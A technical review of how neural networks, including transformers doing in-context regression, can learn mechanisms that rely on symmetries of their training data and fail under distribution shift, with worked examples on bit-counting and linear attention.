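# Neural network mechanisms that depend on symmetries of their training data

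## Symmetric data, symmetric tasks and symmetric networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, that turns an input such as an image or a text into an output such as a label or a next word. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on example data. If the examples have a symmetry, such as pictures appearing equally often at every angle, the network can reach a low error with an internal computation that works only because of that symmetry and can give wrong answers on data without it. The terms used to describe such cases come from group theory and probability, and most of the cases come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks.

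### Groups, orbits and symmetric distributions

Suppose someone photographs handwritten digits from above, with the camera at a random angle each time. The *input distribution* is the probability distribution of a network's inputs, in training or in use. In this example, it determines how likely each possible picture is. Turning a picture by 90 degrees is a transformation of inputs. The turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a *group* because doing any two in succession is equivalent to doing one of the four, the turn by 0 degrees changes nothing, and each turn has an inverse in the set that undoes it. The *orbit* of an input is the set of all inputs that the group can produce from it. The orbit of a photographed 7 contains four pictures under quarter turns and a continuous ring of pictures under all rotations.

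A distribution is *symmetric* under a group if a random input X drawn from it has the same distribution as g·X for every transformation g in the group. Bloem-Reddy and Teh (2019), in *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks*, write this as P(X ∈ B) = P(g·X ∈ B) for every g and every set B of inputs. Under rotations, for example, a picture of a 7 on its side must be as likely as the same picture upright, though the two need not look alike. An earlier draft, *Probabilistic Symmetry and Invariant Neural Networks*, proves that if the group is compact (a technical condition that finite groups and rotations meet), every symmetric distribution can be sampled in two stages. The first stage draws a random orbit, which is the set of all transformed versions of one input, and the second applies a uniformly random member of the group to one representative of that orbit. For photographs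 of handwritten digits at uniformly random angles, the orbit determines the digit and the handwriting, and the angle gives no further information about either.

Real data sets are often less symmetric than they seem. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, contrast baseballs, which appear in photographs in any orientation, with coffee mugs, which mostly appear with the handle at the side. To test for symmetry, they apply random transformations from a symmetry group G to half of a data set and train a small classifier to tell the transformed half from the untouched half. On symmetric data, no classifier can beat 50 per cent accuracy. If every object appears in a single pose, the best possible accuracy is 1 − 1/(2|G|), where |G| is the size of the group, because a random transformation leaves the pose unchanged once in |G| times. For quarter turns this maximum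 is 87.5 per cent, and the classifier reached 86.9 per cent on MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits, nearly all of which are upright. In a data set of crystals written out as text, a classifier could tell original lists of atoms from shuffled ones 95 per cent of the time, even though the order of the atoms should not matter.

### Order, direction and sign

A random sequence is *exchangeable* if its joint distribution is the same in every order. Five cards from a well-shuffled pack are an example: any order of the same five cards is as likely as any other. The cards are not independent, since an ace on the table cannot come up again, so exchangeability asks for less than independence. (De Finetti's theorem describes every infinite exchangeable sequence as independent draws from a distribution that chance picked beforehand.)

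*Rotational invariance* is the corresponding property for directions. After a grain of pollen drifts in still water for a minute, its displacement is equally likely to point in any compass direction. *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023) gives the general method for generating such vectors, which is to draw a length from any distribution and independently draw a direction uniformly from the sphere. The standard Gaussian vector in n dimensions is the case where the length follows a chi distribution with n degrees of freedom.

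*Application of the Cramér-Wold theorem to testing for invariance under group actions* (2021) defines (X₁, …, X_d) as *sign-invariant* if it has the same distribution as (ε₁X₁, …, ε_dX_d) for every choice of the ε's from +1 and −1. For example, a gambler's wins and losses are sign-invariant if the gambler bets on a fair coin and fixes all the stakes in advance. Doubling the stake after each loss breaks the symmetry, because the size of the next result then depends on the sign of the last one.

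These symmetries are related. *More Efficient Exact Group-Invariance Testing* (2022) lists permutations and sign flips next to the orthogonal group, which contains all rotations and reflections, and both are special cases of orthogonal transformations. A rotationally invariant vector in two or more dimensions therefore has exchangeable coordinates and is sign-invariant. The converse is false, as an example with two coordinates shows. If each coordinate is set to +1 or −1 by its own fair coin flip, the pair is exchangeable and sign-invariant. It is also *isotropic*, meaning that its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity. But it is not rotationally invariant, because all the probability is on the four corners of a square, and a 45-degree rotation moves those corners to points that had zero probability.

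### Four things called symmetry

Functions can have symmetries too. A function f is *invariant* under a group if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g and x, and *equivariant* if f(g·x) = g·f(x), so that the output changes to match the change in the input. The name of a photographed digit is invariant under rotation, leaving aside 6 and 9. An arrow that points to the top of the digit is equivariant because it turns with the picture.

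This gives four different things that people call symmetry when they discuss a network.

Symmetry of the data is a property of the input distribution. Symmetry of the correct answer is a property of the task, whether or not any network solves it. Symmetry of the function is a property of what a particular network computes with its current weights. Architectures and training procedures can also be symmetric. An architecture is symmetric if every setting of its weights yields an invariant or equivariant function. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) uses a different condition for training procedures. The prediction must stay the same when we apply the same transformation g to all the training inputs and the test input but keep the labels. If training starts from random weights, the distribution of the prediction must stay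 the same.

Li and colleagues' condition holds for all rotations of the data in the simplest networks, which connect every input number to every unit of the first layer. Such a network uses its input x only through the product Wx, where W is a weight matrix, so rotating all the data by a matrix U has the same effect as rotating W the other way. Gaussian starting weights are equally likely in every rotated version, and each step of gradient descent preserves the rotation between the two sets of weights, so the final predictions agree. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, rescales each coordinate separately and keeps only the symmetry under permutations and sign flips. Losing the rotation symmetry can matter in practice. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained small networks to separate two classes of points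 in the plane. Adam found a curved boundary close to the best possible one. After the data were rotated by π/32, less than six degrees, it found a straight line that generalised poorly.

The digits show how far these properties can come apart.

A dataset of digits photographed at every angle is symmetric under rotation, but the task of deciding whether a digit is upright is not, because the correct answer changes when the picture turns. A network that does this task well must therefore compute a function that is not invariant under rotation. If its initial weights came from earlier training on upright text, the training procedure is not rotationally symmetric either.

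When the task is to identify digits in upright scans, the correct answer is invariant under rotation but the data are not. Lawrence and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on upright MNIST digits, and it classified 98.8 per cent of upright test digits correctly. When they rotated the test digits by random quarter turns, accuracy fell to 40.7 per cent, so the network's function lacked the task's symmetry. About a quarter of those digits would have stayed upright by chance, so accuracy on the rotated ones must have been near 21 per cent.

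A function can also be invariant when neither the data nor the task is symmetric. If a network ends training with equal weight on every pixel, its output depends only on the total amount of ink, which does not change when the image is rotated. If the task is to tell 6s from 9s in upright scans, this network fails because its function is symmetric under half turns, while the data and the correct answers are not.

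Suppose two laboratories scan the same digits, one with every digit upright and the other with every digit on its left side. This quarter turn only permutes the pixels of a square image, so the plain networks of Li and colleagues will do equally well in both laboratories, whether they are trained with gradient descent or Adam. Equal performance is not guaranteed if the laboratories swap test sets, because a symmetric training procedure does not necessarily produce a symmetric function.

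A symmetric architecture makes the network's function symmetric, and this is the only dependence among the four properties. A network that averages its output over the four quarter turns of its input is invariant to those turns, whatever its weights and training data. Lawrence and colleagues' version scored 98.0 per cent on upright test digits.

Whether an asymmetry belongs to the data or the task depends partly on convention. A half turn makes a 6 look like a 9. Lawrence and colleagues count the two as distinct digits that merely look alike, so the correct answer is invariant and the asymmetry lies in the data, where each digit has a usual way up. It also seems natural to say that the turn changes the correct answer, which would put the asymmetry in the task.

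### From symmetric data to invariant functions

Bloem-Reddy and Teh work out how symmetric distributions and symmetric functions are connected. They start from inputs with a symmetric distribution, and they suppose further that the distribution of the output Y, given the input X, does not change when the group acts on X. Under these two assumptions, Bloem-Reddy and Teh prove, one can always write

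Y = f(η, M(X)).

Here M is a *maximal invariant*, a function that is constant on each orbit and takes different values on different orbits. For example, M could turn each of the photographs to a standard pose, or sort an exchangeable sequence of numbers. η is a random number, independent of X, that supplies any randomness in the output that does not come from the input. Since f depends on the input only through M, it is invariant. Conversely, any output of this form has a distribution that the group leaves unchanged.

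A similar result holds for equivariance. Suppose a function τ maps each input to the group element that describes its pose. The network can then undo the pose, apply any function b, and restore the pose, which gives f(x) = τ(x)·b(τ(x)⁻¹·x). For example, it can turn a photograph of a digit upright, draw an arrow to the top of the digit, and turn the arrow back to match the original photograph. If a suitable τ exists, every equivariant relation between a symmetric input and an output has this form once a noise term is included.

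Bloem-Reddy and Teh remark that people typically want invariant models because their inputs look symmetric. The theorem requires a separate assumption, that the answer is symmetric too. Rotating a digit can change the answer to "is this digit upright?" even if all orientations are equally common in the data. The theorem guarantees that an invariant function describing the data exists, but training may settle on another function with nearly the same error. The equality also holds only almost surely, meaning with probability one over inputs from the given distribution, so two functions can agree on every photograph of a digit and disagree on photographs of letters.

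### Mechanisms, prompts and the inputs they meet

A *mechanism* is the internal computation by which a network turns inputs into outputs. This definition is loose. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them that they claim carries out a particular behaviour.

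Many of the mechanisms in this report occur in transformers, the networks behind current language models, which process text as a sequence of small units called tokens. Their characteristic operation is *attention*, which computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It takes the dot product of the query at one position with the key at every position, and converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output at that position is the weighted sum of the values. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so attention without position information is equivariant, meaning that shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way. Language models usually break this symmetry by marking positions and by letting each token attend only to earlier ones.

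Transformers can also do *in-context learning*, which means solving a new task from examples in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) gives the example of a model that translates a new English phrase into French after seeing several translated phrases in the prompt. Such tasks also have symmetries. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) list three for classification from labelled examples. Reordering the examples does not change the correct answer, nor does permuting the coordinates of all the inputs in the same way. If the classes are renamed, the correct answer is renamed in the same way.

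Lutz and colleagues' experiment shows that a network's behaviour can respect a task's symmetries even when they aren't visible in its weights. They trained small attention-only transformers on this kind of classification, and the weight matrices had little visible pattern. Then they trained versions in which every layer had to work under fresh random permutations of the feature and label coordinates. The weights of these versions formed a regular pattern simple enough to write down as an update rule. With predictions averaged over five training runs, the two kinds of network assigned closely matching probabilities to the correct class across 10,000 tasks (R² above 0.98). Lutz and colleagues therefore treat the constrained network as representative of the ordinary one. Their evidence is behavioural, based on the predictions and on how both networks respond to changes in the query and in the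 examples. As they point out, many internal computations can implement the same function, so the match supports their interpretation but doesn't prove that the ordinary network works the same way inside.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the input distribution in training and the one in use, such as a change from upright to rotated digits. It matters for explanations because the weights determine the network's output on each input, but whether those outputs are good on average also depends on the input distribution. Suppose a network estimates the total ink in a photographed digit by adding up the ink in the left half of the picture and doubling the result. We can read this procedure from the weights, but the reason it works depends on the data. When photographs come at every angle, each picture is as likely as the same picture after a half turn, so the two halves hold equal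 ink on average and the estimate has no systematic error. On upright 3s, which have more ink on the right, the same weights give estimates that are too low.

Circuits raise the same issue because researchers judge them on chosen inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which researchers define a capability by a data set of queries that exercise it and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the network's performance on that data set. If the queries share a symmetry, a circuit that works only under that symmetry passes the same test as one that works without it.

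## How a symmetry lets a network skip a computation

A network that estimates the ink in a photographed digit by doubling the ink in the left half never has to examine the right half. The argument that such mechanisms can arise, and that they fail when the symmetry is absent, has five steps:

1. Training constrains only the average *loss*, a number that measures how wrong each output is, on inputs from the training distribution.
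2. If the distribution is symmetric, some quantity that the network would otherwise have to compute is constant, or some of the information in the input is redundant.
3. A mechanism with the constant built in, or one that ignores the redundant information, has nearly the lowest possible loss.
4. This mechanism may be simpler than the full computation, so training may find it first.
5. On inputs without the symmetry, the constant is wrong and the outputs can be wrong too.

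When a network does regression from examples in a prompt, the constant can be the covariance of the inputs. A small example helps show where each of the five steps is open to objection.

### Counting 20 bits out of 100

Suppose a network receives a list of 100 bits and must report the share of ones. To make each training list, a program picks the number of ones at random from 0 to 100 and shuffles the bits. Shuffling makes the bits exchangeable, meaning that all lists with the same number of ones are equally likely. The network could therefore estimate the share from the first 20 bits alone, by counting the ones among them and dividing by 20.

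For shuffled lists with 50 ones, the standard error of this estimate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20 × 80/99) ≈ 0.10,

where the factor 80/99 corrects for drawing without replacement. Over all the training lists the root-mean-square error is about 0.08, compared with 0.29 for a network that always answers 0.5.

If a list of 50 zeros and 50 ones is sorted so that the zeros come first, the first 20 bits are all zeros, so the estimate is 0 and the error is 0.5. There are about 10²⁹ ways to order the list, and a shuffle makes them equally likely, so even a trillion shuffled lists with 50 ones would have only about one chance in 10¹⁷ of including the sorted one. The error is also 0.5 for any other list with 50 ones whose first 20 bits are all alike. About one in 5.7 million shuffled lists with 50 ones starts with 20 identical bits.

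The sorted list is extremely rare in training, but possible. A network with the lowest possible expected loss would have to get it right, because an error on it slightly raises the average loss. If the program instead put exactly 50 ones in every list, a list with 60 ones would be impossible. A network could then answer 0.5 every time with zero loss, and further training on such lists would not correct its answer for 60 ones.

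Since all orders of a list are equally likely, the lists in an orbit are either all possible or all impossible. Neither the sorted list nor the list with 60 ones would appear in an actual training run, so the two cases look alike. But the sorted list is only rare, so more data from the same distribution would eventually help with it. The list with 60 ones is impossible under that distribution, so only a different one can help.

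### The average over an orbit

Write L(x) for the loss on input x. If X has a symmetric distribution, then E[L(g·X)] = E[L(X)] for every transformation g in the group. Averaging the left side over all g, chosen uniformly, gives

E[L(X)] = E[L̄(X)], where L̄(x) is the average of L(g·x) over g.

The expected loss stays the same if the loss on each input is replaced by the average loss over that input's orbit. This holds for any network and any task, because L(x) already takes the correct answer for x into account.

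Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, prove this for any function of the input and add a formula for the variance:

Var L(X) = Var L̄(X) + E[Var_g L(g·X)].

The last term measures how much the loss varies within an orbit. Chen and colleagues use it to explain why data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples, gives steadier estimates. Averaging over orbits removes the term. But since the term does not appear in the expected loss, two networks can have the same expected loss even if one makes moderate errors everywhere on an orbit and the other makes severe errors at a few points.

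If an orbit has m equally likely members, a loss of c on one of them adds only c/m to the orbit's average loss. If the average loss over an orbit is ε, at most a fraction ε/c of its members can have a loss of c or more. For lists with 50 ones, the 20-bit count has a mean squared error of 0.0101, so at most about 4 per cent of these lists can have a squared error of 0.25 or more, and the true figure, as above, is far smaller. While the symmetry lasts, a low training loss therefore limits how common severe errors are, but hardly limits their size.

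The errors of the 20-bit count also cancel, so the estimate averaged over all orders of a list equals the true share exactly. Chen and colleagues give the general version, in which a crude estimate from the first few data points is averaged over all choices of data points to give a standard statistical estimator called a U-statistic.

Image classifiers can perform very unevenly within an orbit. *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022) tests networks on each picture at every whole-degree rotation. After training on randomly rotated pictures from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, a gap of about 30 percentage points remained between average accuracy over all angles and the share of pictures that the network got right at every angle. The network was therefore right at some angles and wrong at others for at least about 30 per cent of the pictures.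 *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) had found that training with random rotations and shifts helps against random transformations but does little against the worst transformation for each picture.

### Objections to the argument

Training can target worst-case performance instead of average loss. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner. A mouse that runs to the corner and ignores the cheese earns almost as much average reward as one that looks for the cheese. Their alternative objective, minimax expected regret, uses an adversary to pick the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. They prove that a policy close to optimal under this objective is also close to optimal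 on any mixture of the available mazes. In the experiments, ordinary training produced mice that ignored the cheese until about 10 per cent of the mazes had it elsewhere, whereas every regret-based method they tried succeeded when only 1 per cent did.

Likewise, an adversary that can reorder lists would test the 20-bit count on sorted lists. But this objection applies only where someone uses such a method, and the guarantee covers only the inputs that the adversary can produce. Some of the regret-based methods also failed when the informative mazes were rare enough.

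Whether a symmetry makes information redundant also depends on the task. If the task were to report the position of the first 1 in a shuffled list, the network would need the order. Even when the task is to report the share of 1s, only the order is strictly redundant. The last 80 bits carry information about the share, which the 20-bit count discards. Discarding it loses little accuracy because the share varies little from one random sample to another, and it varies less as the sample grows. Counting 2,000 bits out of 10,000, instead of 20 out of 100, would reduce the standard error at an even split from 0.10 to 0.01. The argument therefore works best for large inputs, where averages over many coordinates hardly vary.

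Someone might reply that a small loss is still a loss, and that enough training will remove it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make this precise by treating a network as if it chose the rule p with the smallest value of

(bits needed to describe p) + N × (extra bits per example from predicting with p),

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose the full count takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the 20-bit count, and the 20-bit count wastes 0.01 bits per list. Then the full count is the better choice once N exceeds 100,000. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits that also carried a colour and a watermark. The features that their networks relied on changed with the amount of data as the formula predicts.

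This reply works well against a mechanism that is slightly wrong on most inputs, but much less well against one that is badly wrong on a few. For example, a rule could be exact except on lists whose first 20 bits are all alike, where it is off by 0.5. For lists with 50 ones, its mean squared error is about 230,000 times smaller than that of the 20-bit count. If the number of wasted bits is proportional to squared error, eliminating this rule takes about 230,000 times as much data for the same difference in complexity.

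More data does not help if the network lacks the capacity for the full computation. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (Chlon and Chlon, 2026) gives the example of the cosine of the angle between two unit vectors in space, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃, which stays the same when both vectors rotate together. A model with room for only two products can do no better than x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ or a rotated copy of it, which leaves out one axis. Its mean squared error is 1/9 for independent random directions. A rotation-invariant model with two products can only output a constant, and its error is at least 1/3. The model that leaves out an axis has the lower mean squared error, but it is much less accurate for some pairs of vectors than for others. For example, when both vectors point along the third axis, it outputs 0 instead of the correct 1.

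Chlon and Chlon derive exactly how much staying symmetric raises the loss of a model with k such products. A symmetry groups directions into blocks and mixes the directions within each block, so a symmetric model must keep or drop each block whole. For directions in space, the blocks have sizes 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The loss rises by (U − I)/(2σ²), where U is the signal in the k strongest directions, I is the signal in the best set of whole blocks with at most k directions in total, and σ² is the noise variance.

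Attention compares two tokens through a fixed number of products, so the same limit applies to it. Chlon and Chlon used squared error to train attention units with 1 to 20 products to reproduce a symmetric similarity score. The units were almost perfectly symmetric at 1, 4, 9 and 16 products, where whole blocks fit, and clearly asymmetric at every other size. The theory was less exact for ordinary attention. When that attention was concentrated on few tokens, asymmetric units beat every symmetric unit built from whole blocks at 16 of the 20 sizes. However, capacity gives no reason to break the symmetry if the available models include each model's average over the group, because that average does at least as well.

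The argument so far shows only that some mechanisms have a low training loss but fail elsewhere. Similarly, the theorem on ordinary training by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that if mazes that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one are rare enough, some policy within a given distance of the best average reward pursues the wrong goal. Whether training selects such a policy depends on the training procedure.

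There is good evidence that networks often learn simple statistics first. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) describes a network trained to remove noise from CIFAR10 images. For about the first 1,000 steps, it did equally well on real images and on random Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance, so it was not yet using any finer structure. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review similar findings for language models, whose predictions first track the frequencies of single tokens, then pairs, then triples.

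But a simple mechanism need not depend on a symmetry, and for the bit lists it probably would not. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, prove that a linear model with a strictly convex loss becomes invariant when it minimises the loss averaged over a group of linear transformations. For the bit lists, the model would put equal weight on all 100 bits, which gives the exact answer. Training would settle on the first 20 only if something other than the data singled them out, for example, if the network could read only 20 bits. Lyle and colleagues point out that nonlinear networks have no such guarantee. Linear models can also fail to become invariant when their training target is noisy. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models*, find that this noise keeps the learned weights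 asymmetric even when samples are plentiful.

A network's first solution may also change with more training. The noise-removing network began to use finer structure after its first 1,000 steps. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study inputs that are lists of +1s and −1s. The label depends on the product of the first two numbers, while the third number agrees with the label only most of the time. They prove that if the exceptions are rare enough, a small network learns the third number first and still relies on it after as much training as it would need to learn the product alone. Preliminary experiments suggest that with a fixed share of exceptions, the network eventually learns the product but also keeps the third number, in a separate group of units.

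Losing the symmetry does not always make the constant wrong. The list 0101… is as far from a shuffled list as the sorted one is, but its first 20 bits give exactly the right share of 1s. To predict a failure, we have to identify the constant that the mechanism relies on and show that the new inputs change it. A simple mechanism can also be safer than a complex one. Marty and colleagues marked pictures of digits with watermarks that revealed their source. In their theory, a network with enough data switches from using the digit's shape to using these more complex cues, which can fail on pictures from a new source.

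### Shortcuts, memorisation and wrong goals

Researchers already have names for several other ways a network can do well in training and badly afterwards. The closest is *shortcut learning*, or reliance on a spurious correlation. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow natural-language instructions, defines it through a visual cue that is irrelevant to the task but statistically dependent on it in training. A robot that has learned the shortcut acts on the cue and ignores the instruction. The test is to pair the instruction for one task with the cue for another and see which the robot follows.

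The bit lists contain no such cue, because the order of a shuffled list is independent of the share of ones. The 20-bit count fails because it leaves out relevant bits.

The shortcut in LaBonte and Muthukumar's model exists because the training data lack a symmetry, unlike the 20-bit count, which works because its training data have one. In their model, the third number disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of cases, so it is a useful cue when λ is small. At λ = 1/2, flipping the number's sign leaves the joint distribution of inputs and labels unchanged, and the cue becomes useless.

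*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) uses "shortcut" more broadly, for any spurious rule that holds in the training distribution and fails in the real world. That would arguably include the 20-bit count. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field has no agreed formal definition of the term.

*Memorisation* means storing the answers to particular training examples. Testing a network on new examples from the same distribution usually reveals it. A network that had memorised its training lists would do badly on newly shuffled ones, but the 20-bit count does exactly as well on new lists as on the training lists.

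A result on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, is harder to classify. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) reports that a learning method that normally masters this task failed on the test problems when the split into training and test problems was itself symmetric, because the split kept whole orbits out of training. In some cases, moving a single problem from the training set to the test set raised test accuracy from 0 to 98 per cent. Memorisation could also produce a score of zero on unseen problems, but it would not explain this improvement, since a method that had only memorised would gain nothing from having one fewer example. The test problems were like the list with 60 ones, except that an ordinary test revealed the failure.

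Abdel Sadek and colleagues define *goal misgeneralisation* as a failure in which a system keeps its abilities in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal from the intended one. For example, the mouse runs skilfully through a new maze to an empty corner. The 20-bit count is a simpler failure, because it just gets the answer wrong on a sorted list.

Goal misgeneralisation is a kind of behaviour, and reliance on a symmetry can be its cause. Suppose every training maze is its own mirror image, with cheese in both the left and right corners and a reward for reaching either. The training distribution is then symmetric under reflection, and a mouse can earn the full reward by always running left without checking for cheese. In a maze with cheese only on the right, which could not have appeared in training, the same mouse runs to the empty left corner.

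## Rotational invariance: regression from examples in the prompt

Suppose a prompt lists several input vectors with a number for each, and ends with a vector whose number is missing. If the numbers follow a linear rule, least squares finds that rule. Part of the least-squares calculation measures how widely the inputs spread in each direction and corrects for that spread. A network trained on inputs that spread equally in all directions can leave this part out.

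In 2022, Garg and colleagues made regression from examples in the prompt a standard test of in-context learning. They trained transformers on random linear problems and found that the predictions closely matched those of least squares, but diverged from them when the inputs were rescaled. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) explained this divergence for a network small enough to solve exactly.

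### What one layer of attention learns

In Zhang and colleagues' setting, each training prompt has N examples. Every input xᵢ is a vector of d numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ, and its label is yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ. The network is not given the weights w, which change from prompt to prompt, while Λ stays the same.

The network is a single layer of *linear attention*, which uses the raw dot products of queries and keys where ordinary attention would first convert them into positive weights. For a prompt with M examples, its prediction is

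ŷ = x_queryᵀ A · (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where A is a matrix that training adjusts. (The layer has other weights, but in this setting they start at zero and stay there.) Substituting yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ gives

ŷ = x_queryᵀ A S w, with S = (1/M) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The correct answer is x_queryᵀ w, so A has to undo S. Least squares computes S from the prompt and inverts it. The layer can't do this because A is the same for every prompt, so at best it can store a matrix that works well for a typical S.

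To find that matrix, average the squared error over the query and the hidden weights. The result is the trace of Λ(AS − I)(AS − I)ᵀ, which we then average over training prompts. Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives A·E[S²] = Λ. For Gaussian inputs, E[S²] = ΛΓ, where

Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ / N) I.

The solution is therefore A = Γ⁻¹, and the trained layer predicts

ŷ = x_queryᵀ Γ⁻¹ · (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

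When the prompts are long, Γ and S are both close to Λ, so they nearly cancel. Zhang and colleagues also prove that gradient descent with very small steps reaches this solution from suitable starting weights, so for this one network, training does produce the mechanism that skips the computation.

If the inputs are isotropic with unit variance, Λ is the identity and Γ is 1 + (d + 1)/N times the identity. The layer then averages yᵢxᵢ, takes the dot product with the query, and shrinks the result a little. This is exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, starting from zero weights, with a step size of 1/(1 + (d + 1)/N). With 20-dimensional inputs and 100 examples per training prompt, the step size is 0.83. One step is enough only because the average of xxᵀ is the identity, so any claim that the layer does gradient descent must include that condition.

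Rotational invariance determines the form of A even without the explicit formula. Rotating all the inputs and the hidden weights together leaves every label unchanged. If the inputs are rotationally invariant, the rotated prompts are also as likely as the originals, so a matrix A and its rotated version OᵀAO have the same expected loss. Because the loss is strictly convex in A, only one A minimizes it. That A must equal all its rotated versions, so it is a multiple of the identity. *In-context classification* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a classification task and finds that, with finitely many training prompts, the learned matrix can keep a part that depends on direction.

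The network can also skip the inversion for a stretched Gaussian with covariance Λ, by storing approximately Λ⁻¹. This distribution is symmetric under the transformations Λ^(1/2) O Λ^(−1/2), which unstretch a vector, rotate it and stretch it again. The mechanism needs the inputs to have the same spread in every prompt. If that spread is also equal in all directions, the stored matrix reduces to a single number.

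### A stretched prompt, worked by hand

In a simple example, inputs have two coordinates, the hidden weights are (1, 1), and the layer was trained on long isotropic prompts, so A is practically the identity. The prompt has four examples at the corners of a square, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with labels 2, 0, 0 and −2. The average of yᵢxᵢ is (1, 1), which matches the hidden weights, so the layer predicts the correct label for every query.

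Stretching the square into a rectangle with corners (±2, ±0.5) changes S to diag(4, 0.25). The labels are now 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5, and the average of yᵢxᵢ is (4, 0.25). For the query (1, 1), the layer predicts 4.25 instead of the correct 2. For (1, −1), it predicts 3.75 instead of 0. Least squares would recover the true weights (1, 1) from any two of these examples that don't lie on one line through the origin.

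A single test query may not reveal the problem. For the query (1, 4), the overestimate along the first axis cancels the underestimate along the second, and the layer outputs the correct value, 5. Averaged over random hidden weights and Gaussian queries with covariance diag(4, 0.25), the mean squared error is 8.5 times that of a network that always outputs 0.

Doubling all the inputs preserves any rotational invariance but makes S four times the identity. With the square's corners at (±2, ±2), the average of yᵢxᵢ is (4, 4), and every prediction is four times the correct answer. In general, as Zhang and colleagues show, multiplying the inputs by c multiplies the prediction by c² relative to the truth. Once c exceeds √2, the layer does worse than always predicting 0. Rotational invariance makes A a multiple of the identity, but the scale of the training inputs determines which multiple, so training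 also builds the assumption of a fixed scale into the weights.

The square also shows that the mechanism needs only isotropic inputs of the right scale at test time, such as random vectors of +1s and −1s, rather than rotational invariance. For a layer trained on 20-dimensional Gaussian inputs with 100 examples per prompt and tested on prompts of the same length, the expected squared error is 17.4 per cent of the variance of the correct answer on Gaussian inputs and 16.0 per cent on vectors of ±1s. Invariance under sign flips and permutations is enough to make inputs isotropic, because the sign flips make the average product of any two different coordinates zero and the permutations make the average squares equal.

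A wrong scale does less damage when the network only has to choose a class. *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar layer trained to tell apart two Gaussian clusters that share a covariance matrix Λ. For long training prompts, the layer's weights approach 2Λ⁻¹, and the guarantee of accurate predictions assumes the same Λ at test time. Doubling the inputs multiplies the layer's log-odds by four but doesn't change their sign. The layer would still pick the more likely class, but with too much confidence. For example, it would give a probability of 98 per cent where the correct one is 73 per cent. Stretching the inputs in one direction is worse, because it tilts the boundary between the classes.

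### Which shifts the layer tolerates

The formula also shows which distribution shifts are harmless. Zhang and colleagues distinguish task shift (a change in the rule behind the labels), query shift (a change in the query alone) and covariate shift (a change in the inputs throughout the prompt).

The trained layer tolerates task shifts because A depends only on the inputs. The hidden weights can have any size and direction. Noise in the labels averages out over a long prompt. If the labels are a nonlinear function of the inputs, the layer approaches the best linear predictor, as long as the inputs keep their training distribution. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for labels of the form f(xᵀw). The layer learns only the linear component of f, and the rest acts as extra noise. For f(z) = z² and Gaussian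 inputs, the linear component is zero, so the layer learns nothing useful from the examples.

Query shifts are also harmless when the prompt is long, because S is then close to Λ and A cancels it whatever the query is. But if the prompt has fewer examples than the inputs have dimensions, a query can be perpendicular to every example, and a layer trained on isotropic inputs then outputs 0. Garg and colleagues saw the same in full transformers.

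Covariate shifts change S while A stays the same, which is the failure in the worked example.

The weights also depend on the length of the training prompts, N. It appears in Γ because a layer trained on short prompts learns to shrink its predictions to allow for random variation in S. Longer test prompts reduce that variation, but the shrinkage remains. A layer trained with 40 examples per prompt in 20 dimensions would give only about 66 per cent of the correct value on an isotropic prompt of unlimited length. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the excess error has one term that falls as 1/M, where M is the length of the test prompt, and another that falls as 1/N² and doesn't depend on M.

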